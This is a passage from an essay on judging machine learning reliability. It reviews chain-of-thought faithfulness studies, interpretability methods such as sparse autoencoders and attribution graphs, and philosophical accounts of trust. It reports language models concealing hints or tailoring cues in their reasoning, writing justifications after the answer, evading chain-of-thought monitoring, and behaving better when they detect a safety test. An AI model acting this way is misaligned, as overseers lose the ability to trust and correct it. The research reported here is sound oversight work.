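In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the suggested answer after a hint was added to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

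Young's second procedure searched the reasoning for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to three other language models. The two procedures gave different results for the same texts.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
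| Hidden labels in the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is widest for the professor. A word search counts any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A text might contain a mention of the professor, a promise to solve the problem independently, and then a faulty argument that arrives at the professor's answer. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on the definition, which can change the result by more than 40 points.

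For the same reason, the newer figures are not evidence that models have improved. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed since. He also ran each question only once without a hint, so some changes of answer may have been due to chance, although his settings kept randomness low.

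Users often see only the final answer, which can omit information that appears in the longer reasoning before it. By a simple word count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Some newer models follow hints too rarely for the test to be informative, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, but others still follow them. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* takes the rate at which a model follows a hint without disclosing it and subtracts the rate at which it picks the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

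### Cues that arrive through tools

In all these tests the cue is in the prompt. Models that act as agents, using tools such as a mailbox or a web browser, also encounter cues in what the tools return. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions without a neutral answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They also gave the models information about the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. This information was either in the user's message or in the output of a tool.

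Let $F$ be the share of answers that match the user's preference, and $V$ the share of those whose reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer to it. The share of all answers that match without such a statement is then

$$U = F(1 - V).$$

If half the answers match and the reasoning records the decision in 60 per cent of those, $U$ is 20 per cent. In all 15 models, $V$ was lower when the information came from a tool, and also when the model had to infer the preference. With summaries and raw material pooled, $V$ was 0.08 to 0.77 lower for tools than for user messages.

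Some of these silent matches may be coincidences. Each question had two opposing sides, so an answer unaffected by the preference could still match it about half the time, and 43 to 58 per cent of all answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the information. Still, $V$ may be lower for tools partly because the models used this information less, not only because their reasoning left it out.

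Instructing the models to name the source of every piece of information did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference in $U$ between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed the difference mainly because $U$ rose for messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 0.07.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and judge whether an answer had been tailored. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Reading the chain of thought in addition to the prompt and answer raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the information was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool.

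### Omitted reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat an incomplete account as a false one. A short text cannot report everything that happens in a large network, so failing to mention a hint does not prove that the steps in the text played no part in the answer. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. Replacing each of these texts with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so those answers depended on the text. They also found that an unmentioned hint can act through the text, by changing the steps that lead to the answer.

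They also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor hint, at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor close to 90 per cent of the time for one model, gemma-3-4b-it. They take this as evidence that brevity explains the usual omission. With hidden labels or black squares as the hint, extra samples made almost no difference.

The figure for 16 samples looks more reassuring than it is. If each sample independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

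$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89,$$

yet a person who read one sample would miss the hint 87 per cent of the time. The distinction between incomplete and false accounts matters for a theory of explanation, but less for a hospital. If the chain of thought describes the lungs accurately and leaves out the printed tag, the hospital still doesn't learn about the fault.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each answer can come with a plausible argument, and the contradiction is visible only when someone compares the two.

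### When the answer depends on the reasoning

A chain of thought is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. In *Correlation or Causation* (2025), Fu, Bao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with random steps and let the model answer from those. They also tried having the user suggest a wrong answer in the question. The results for GPT-4 on arithmetic were as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy, addition | Accuracy, multiplication |
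|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | 99.8% | 81.6% |
| Random reasoning | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| User suggests a wrong answer | 82.6% | 84.8% |

GPT-4 could add without writing out steps, so the steps it did write were more like an explanation added afterwards. But its sums became less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. When it multiplied, its answers depended heavily on the steps, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not make them less accurate.

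Random steps can mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no steps, so a fall in accuracy does not prove that the model needed the original ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on addition fell from 99.6 to 27.8 per cent with random steps, but a model that multiplies with 99 per cent accuracy is unlikely to need written steps to add. The test shows that the text affects the answer, which is necessary but not sufficient for the text to be a reason for the answer.

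Some answers also seem to be settled before the reasoning starts. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recorded models' activations, the responses of their neurons, just before the models began to write. The difference between the average activations for two answers gives a direction, and the position of a model's activations along this direction predicted its final answer. Pushing the activations along the same direction, known as steering, changed the answer. The models then wrote reasoning for the new answer, some of it based on invented premises and some ending in a conclusion that did not follow.

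METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is more hopeful in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for demanding tasks, rather than a story about how the model works. An inspector would then trust the text more when the task requires many steps. The results for complex hints in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* fit this view, since undisclosed use of such hints fell close to the level without a hint. But the models also followed complex hints less often overall, so there was less use to disclose.

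This advice does little to help detect shortcuts. A printed tag or a professor's opinion makes a task easier, so a model can use it without writing anything down. Someone inspecting the written reasoning would therefore learn more about the hard parts of a task than about these cues.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that an observer is less able to tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and concluded that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a network repeat internal steps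 without writing them out. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Features inside the network

Anyone who has a model's weights can look inside the network for the reasons behind its predictions, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Grote and colleagues consider it a promising way to judge whether a model's procedure is reliable, but they warn that the research is too new to make this possible soon.

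The engineers could start with single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept often involves many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to separate these mixtures.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. For each token, this gives a list of numbers $x$.
2. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one candidate feature.
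3. A decoder rebuilds the activations from the features, $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$.
4. Training adjusts both parts to minimise
$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$
The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises the use of many features, so that only a few are active for any token.
5. People, or another language model, read the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a name.

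These internal features are patterns of activity, whereas the features discussed so far were properties of the input. Ideally the two correspond, so that one internal feature is active whenever the text mentions a woman, for example.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and its activations are $(2.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder might represent this as two units of a "nursing" feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and one unit of a "female" feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, since

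$$2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).$$

Neither neuron stands for "female", but an engineer can now remove that feature and leave $(2, 0)$. This is called ablation. In steering, the engineer adds to the feature or subtracts from it. In both cases, the engineer then runs the rest of the model as usual and checks whether its output changes. Without such a test, a feature's name is only a guess based on the texts in which it is active.

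### Removing a gender shortcut

Marks, Rager and colleagues applied these methods to a shortcut in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. On a balanced test set, in which half of each profession were women, the classifier identified the profession correctly only about 62 per cent of the time. In about 87 per cent of cases, it labelled men as professors and women as nurses.

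The researchers identified the internal features that most affected the classifier's output, read example texts that activated each one, and marked those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Many of these responded to names or pronouns. Removing the marked features raised accuracy on the balanced test set to about 88 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the same one-sided data, with the features still removed, raised accuracy to 93 per cent, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

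This is close to what the hospital would like to do with its tag. The repair needed no data in which the shortcut failed, and the gain in accuracy is strong evidence that the researchers had found real causes of the classifier's errors. But the case was a favourable one, because the language model was tiny by current standards, the researchers knew that gender was the shortcut, and anyone can see that a pronoun is irrelevant to someone's profession.

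### Tracing the steps of an answer

An attribution graph links internal features across layers to show how a model arrived at one answer. Researchers first replace parts of the network with components similar to sparse autoencoders, which predict the output of each part from a few active features. They add whatever these components fail to reproduce as an error term, so that the substitute network gives the same answer as the original. They also hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product,

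$$\text{effect}_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. If $a_s$ is 2 and the weight is 0.3, feature $s$ adds 0.6 to the input of feature $t$. Removing the weak links leaves a diagram that leads from the prompt to the answer.

The diagram describes the substitute network, so researchers test it on the original. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in the middle of their diagram for this prompt. When they replaced these features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This confirmed the link between the state and the capital. A map of the input words could not have revealed that link,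 because "Texas" was not in the prompt.

Barez and colleagues retell two cases from the same research in which the internal steps differed from the stated ones. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features worked like entries in a lookup table for approximate addition, adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other features calculated the sum. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the case doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally wrong.

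The other case involved written reasoning. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because 0.8 times 5 is 4. An inspector who read the derivation would have wrongly concluded that the model used the cosine to find the answer.

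### What internal explanations miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Part of the computation always ends up in unlabeled error terms, so the graph will not show a shortcut that lies there. Because the method holds the attention pattern fixed, it also cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

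Even a graph that leaves nothing out may not be the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined this in networks that were small enough to search exhaustively and computed simple logical functions. One such function is "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for each input whether it alone is true. For the same network, the researchers found many subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour, and several interpretations of a single subnetwork, all of which passed the usual tests.

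The hospital can act without choosing between two such explanations if both imply that erasing the tag changes the diagnosis. If only one includes the tag, the hospital needs another intervention to tell them apart.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, especially on requests unlike those in the training data. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority. But a linear probe, like a concept test, needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so the result is stronger evidence against using autoencoders to find a known concept than against using them to look for an unknown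 one.

A ranking of internal features is an explanation that also needs to be checked. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested such rankings on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative using the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder, and scored the features with SHAP and other attribution methods. They then steered 116 of the features one at a time and measured the effect on the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

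Among many correlations, some will look significant by chance, so Xie and Al-Moubayed applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold for significance. Six of their 15 main tests remained significant. Four of the six came from a linear probe, for which three of the attribution methods are mathematically identical, so those four amount to only two separate findings. The correlation between SHAP's ranking of importance and the measured effects remained significant for both kinds of probe, but it was weak, at 0.26 and 0.28. SHAP's scores did not predict whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". For the more complex probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is again weak evidence that they are accurate.

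A weakness in the experiment could explain some of the failure. Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain the probes' output, but measured the effect of steering on GPT-2's output. A SHAP score could be accurate for a probe and still fail to predict what GPT-2 does, because the two may use the same feature differently. They chose this design deliberately, since people who study internal features usually want to know about the language model.

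Their results also suggest that attribution detects additions better than omissions. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP picked out the changed internal features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Similarly, the scores for the untagged X-ray do not show that a tag would have changed the diagnosis.

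### Internal inspection in developers' assessments

Developers have begun to use internal features to assess their own models. One concern is that a model may detect a safety test and behave better during it than in ordinary use. Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that a situation looks like a test, but a model could also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Anthropic investigated this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in the model's system card, a September 2025 report on its capabilities and risks. Researchers found internal features related to fake or suspicious content that had strengthened during training. When they suppressed features of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour in those tests had depended partly on signs that the scenario was artificial.

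This is much the same fault as the hospital's tag, since the signs were present in the tests but would be missing from many real requests. However, suppressing internal features can disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the increase in misbehaviour is an imperfect estimate of how the model would act outside a test.

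## Whether reliability can be established without inspection

Heatmaps, concept tests and internal features all need checks of their own, so a hospital might prefer to do without them. It could try its X-ray model at ten other hospitals and spend a year comparing the labels with later diagnoses, without examining which features the model uses. People already rely on thermometers, drugs and specialists without knowing how they work. Philosophers disagree about whether testing alone could similarly justify relying on an opaque model.

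### Instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He argues that this justification comes neither from the model's track record nor from the grounds on which people trust instruments and experts.

A model's score on held-out data is a kind of track record. Duede considers it insufficient, partly because equally accurate models can behave differently in use. No test set contains every kind of extreme case, and he points out that real data often have fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are far more common than under a bell curve. For example, a value more than ten units from the centre has a probability of roughly $10^{-23}$ under the standard bell curve, but about 6 per cent under the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar hump in the middle.

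The argument from fat tails is the weaker of the two. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, as long as the held-out images and the future ones come from the same source, so fat tails don't invalidate an estimate of the share of correct labels. They matter when a few rare mistakes do far more harm than the rest, or when the model predicts a quantity and its errors can be of any size.

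The rest of Duede's argument runs as follows.

1. People are justified in relying on an instrument if a dependable physical process connects it to the world, or if they know the principles that its procedure applies and when those principles hold.
2. People are justified in relying on an expert if somebody can evaluate the expert's reasons.
3. A neural network is a calculation and not a physical process, and its opacity hides both its principles and its reasons, if it has any.
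4. If scientists are justified in relying on neural networks, the justification must therefore be of a new kind.

The Geiger counter, for example, relies on a physical process. A radioactive particle frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees more, and the device registers the resulting charge. Users need not understand such processes. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know why their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus long before anyone knew about pH. Computer simulations instead apply mathematical methods to equations, and Duede thinks users must know why those methods are sound. His example of relying on experts is a physicist who accepts a theorem without being able to follow the proof, which is reasonable because other mathematicians have checked it.

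Duede says that attribution methods do not give access to reasons in this sense, because they estimate how the output would change if the input changed, and people must infer the reason from that. People do not evaluate a colleague's argument by estimating how she would have answered a different question. Duede still calls these methods promising because they apply observation and experiment to the model itself, and he suggests that they may provide the new kind of justification.

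Simulations are sometimes less transparent than the premise about instruments suggests. Doboszewski and Elder describe simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astrophysicists compared these simulations with eleven observational constraints, and no simulation satisfied all eleven. They know which equations went into the programs, but they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements. Scientists can therefore know the principles of a procedure without knowing where it fails, so the difference between simulations and neural networks is partly one of degree.

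In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan doubts that opacity is the main obstacle. She compares a network that detects melanoma in photographs of moles with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. The two are about equally opaque. But doctors have long had evidence that the look of a mole indicates cancer, whereas the supposed link between facial shape and orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and research outside the model can reduce it.

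Her argument is about what scientists can understand with a model, and it only partly applies to reliability. Evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer does not show that the network uses the mole rather than, say, a ruler that doctors place beside suspicious moles.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilists point out that people know what is in front of them by sight without knowing how vision works. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021. In the latest version, *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time.

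Since nobody can observe reliability directly, people must judge it by indicators outside the algorithm. Grote and colleagues list four from earlier versions of the theory: formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, past successes and failures in use, and the trust of relevant experts. Durán now sorts the indicators into technical performance, connection with scientific knowledge, and acceptance through scientific debate. He compares this with the microscope, whose reliability depends on the optics behind its construction, its users' knowledge, and a community that can dispute what those users report.

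Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It achieved an AUC of 0.954 on over 1,850 identity photographs. (Durán reads this as the share of faces labelled correctly, which an AUC does not measure, but his argument does not depend on this reading.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still judges the network unreliable because it has no connection with what researchers know about crime. He suggests that transparency, by contrast, might justify believing the network's classifications, since one could show how it computed them.

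The example supports outside indicators less than it seems to. Random labels break the link between the label and every feature, including any shortcut, so Wu and Zhang's check could not have revealed a shortcut, though inspection might have. Sullivan reports that heatmaps of the sexual orientation classifier emphasised makeup and hairstyle, although its developers were interested in facial shape. In a footnote to the preprint of his chapter, Durán grants that an explanation could show that the criminality network ignored scientifically relevant features.

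Judging a model by its connection with scientific knowledge can also require inspection. BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, searches a graph of relations between diseases, genes and drugs, which biologists can compare with what they know. The hospital's X-ray network has no such graph, so the engineers would have to examine its features to find out whether it applies medical knowledge. Otherwise they can only check its outputs. Durán also accepts this method, and says that clinical trials could have justified the baricitinib proposal even if it had come from a system without biological knowledge.

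Grote and colleagues object that a history of use and the trust of experts count as evidence only in a field with settled standards, and that machine learning unsettles the standards of the fields it enters. Judges, for example, disagree about how much to rely on algorithmic risk estimates. If nobody knows what proper use is, a record of it cannot establish much. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose a way to tell how far a model should be believed, which is what it was supposed to provide.

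Defenders can reply that standards develop with use. A hospital could run the model alongside its radiologists for a year before anyone acts on its labels. But that record would cover only one version of the model in one place. Durán himself cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to local doctors' judgement. Retraining also produces a new model, whose features may differ from those of the version with the good record. And because Durán gives the indicators no fixed weights, two hospitals could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the model is reliable.

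### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demonstrated accuracy should count for more than explanation in judging medical software, as it does for drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium today although its mechanism remains uncertain, because studies of patients showed that these drugs work.

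This comparison supports relying on clinical trials more than on held-out scores, but Grote and colleagues note that trials of machine learning models raise methodological problems that drug trials do not. A tablet has the same composition everywhere, while the input to an X-ray model depends on each hospital's machines and practices. A model that relies on a tag printed on the X-rays could pass a trial at the hospital that prints the tag and fail at others.

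In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretable models as a means to other goals, such as justified belief or preventing discrimination, and can often reach those goals in other ways. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports a related view, that explanations serve best as a sanity check, and that cleaning the data or adding a program that flags unfamiliar inputs fixes many faults more efficiently.

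A model's reliability can be established without inspection only where there are other ways to test it. In the asthma case, tests on past patients could not have revealed the danger, and the obvious outside test, letting the model decide whom to send home, would have exposed patients to it.

### Models that people can read

In an influential 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models for such decisions that people can read from the start, rather than explain opaque models or trust them unexplained. Doboszewski and Elder recount one of her examples, in which the news organisation ProPublica built a model that reproduced the risk scores of COMPAS. ProPublica's model was biased against black people, but this did not establish that COMPAS was biased, because a different procedure could have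 produced the same scores.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that this is not generally true if developers put in enough work and knowledge of the subject. The pneumonia data support her, since Caruana and colleagues' readable model did slightly better than random forests. Evidence from physics is mixed. Doboszewski and Elder cite researchers at the Large Hadron Collider who expect neural networks to perform better but be less interpretable, and a 2022 study of astronomical catalogues that found no such trade-off.

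How useful a readable model is depends largely on the data. With a table of patient data, a doctor can dispute a curve that relates age or blood pressure to the risk of death. A curve for the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist, however accurate the model. In protein folding, a readable model would have to compete with AlphaFold, a deep network that Durán notes can predict structures with atomic accuracy even when no similar structure is known.

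Readability also comes in degrees. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli distinguishes models a person can take in all at once, such as a simple regression, from models a person can inspect only piece by piece, such as a long list of rules. He places deep networks in neither group. Developers can still make a system of networks partly readable. R2D2, a method for reconstructing images from radio telescope data, uses a series of networks, each refining the image from the one before. Astronomers can look at every intermediate image, although each network remains opaque.

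A hospital could apply the same idea by having one network outline the suspected lesion and a short written rule assign a label based on the outline's size and position. A radiologist could then check the outline against the X-ray. The tag could affect the label only by distorting the outline, and the radiologist might notice the distortion.

### Stakes and double standards

Sullivan argues that the evidence people need before accepting a model depends on what would follow from an error. Philosophers call this inductive risk. A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose that a label is correct with probability $p$, that acting on a correct label brings a benefit $B$, and that acting on a wrong one causes a loss $C$. Acting on the label is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)C$, that is, if

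$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The label has to be right more than half the time if the loss equals the benefit, and more than 95 per cent of the time if the loss is 19 times the benefit.

Sullivan concludes that higher stakes require both stronger outside evidence and more transparency, including better verification that explanations are faithful. For instance, researchers should use a more reliable explanation method when the stakes are high, even if it needs much more computing power. She limits this conclusion to explaining and understanding phenomena, and leaves open whether some high-stakes uses might need less transparency.

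By this calculation, a hospital that only wants correct diagnoses needs more evidence, but not necessarily from inspection. If a CT scan confirms or corrects every label before treatment, outside evidence is enough even when a mistake could be fatal. Duede agrees that opacity does not matter where people can verify the outputs independently. Inspection is more valuable when the correct diagnosis becomes known only years later or after a patient has been harmed.

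Some critics object that such demands hold machines to a stricter standard than people. Hospitals, for example, hire radiologists based on their training and record, without examining their brains. Huang and Grote describe this objection to the right to an explanation, which critics say requires more transparency than public services or even the best science provide. Zerilli's classification gives the objection some support, because he lists humans alongside deep networks as systems whose workings nobody can follow in detail.

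Zerilli argues that an explanation can justify a decision without being complete or even realistic, if it roughly resembles everyday talk about beliefs and goals and tracks the system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard example is a chess program, whose moves people can predict by treating it as if it knew the rules and wanted to win. Engineers can test whether an explanation tracks behaviour. If "the model responds to cloudy patches" is a good explanation of the X-ray model, it should predict the labels the model gives new X-rays, including those with a tag and no patch.

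Radiologists and models also differ in ways that justify examining a model more closely than a new colleague. A radiologist knows without being told that a printed tag is not a symptom, and colleagues can ask what she saw. Her bad habits affect only her own hospital, while a fault in a model shared by 100 hospitals affects all of them. The closer examination could consist of wider testing, without inspecting the model's features.

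### Opaque tools in black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder's study shows what wider testing can involve. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world into a virtual instrument nearly the size of the Earth. Its data are so sparse that many different images fit them, so the astronomers reconstruct each image with several algorithms and trust only the features that all the results share. For Sagittarius A*, they accepted the ring but not the positions of the bright spots on it, which varied with the method. The work is slow. For example, an image published in 2025 used data from 2021. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting machine learning, which could speed up the work.

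1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of biases that enter through the design of the method.
3. They test the method on cases they have already studied by other means.
4. For cases beyond that range, they check that its results agree with those of independent methods.

None of the conditions requires anyone to inspect the model's internal workings. An example from cosmology shows why the first condition matters. A model estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 per cent from the properties of a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and its developers could not easily find out why because the model was opaque.

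Doboszewski and Elder's example of success is the search for asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their results then reported 2,487 more. Astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701, or 68 per cent. Doboszewski and Elder see no problem with the network's reliability here, but almost a third of its reports were not confirmed, so it was reliable only in combination with the astronomers. Checking the reported trails can identify false alarms, but it can't show how many trails the network missed.

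Agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods are independent. If two methods each show a false ring in a black hole image 10 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both do so in 1 per cent of cases. If the false ring comes from an assumption they share, both may show it 10 per cent of the time. PRIMO, a machine learning method that sharpened the image of the black hole M87* by a factor of two, learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes. Their assumed mass came partly from the telescope's earlier image, so PRIMO's agreement with that image is not fully independent confirmation. However, a version trained on random structures instead of simulated black holes could still reconstruct images of black holes accurately.

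Astronomers can wait for independent results, since a wrong image of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone. A hospital can meet the same conditions by collecting X-rays from many places and comparing labels with CT scans or laboratory tests. But doing this for every patient would use up the time the model was supposed to save, and checking only a sample may miss a rare fault.

### How inspection and outside tests divide the work

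Suppose that 1 per cent of the X-rays at a new hospital carry the tag, and that the model gets all of them wrong. This lowers its accuracy by at most one percentage point. In a test on 1,000 X-rays, with accuracy near 90 per cent, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or about one percentage point. The hospital could not distinguish the effect of the tag from chance.

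Suppose an engineer notices that a few heatmaps highlight the tag. This proves little, because heatmaps of sound networks can highlight tags too, but it gives the engineer something specific to test. The engineer can paste the tag onto 100 untagged X-rays and compare the labels before and after, which takes 200 runs of the model. If 60 labels change, the model relies on the tag. Comparing its accuracy on tagged and untagged X-rays from the new hospital then shows whether that reliance makes it less accurate there.

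Inspection can also follow a test result. If a model's accuracy drops at a second hospital, the score does not show why, but inspection can suggest possible causes for engineers to test one at a time. If inspection suggests nothing, the hospital still has to rely on broad testing and on monitoring the model in use, because a fault may involve a feature that nobody recognised as suspicious.

Doctors can sometimes test a model's reasons without an experiment. When a readable model associates asthma with a lower risk of death, they can check the hospital's records to see how many of the asthma patients went straight to intensive care, before the model influences any admissions.
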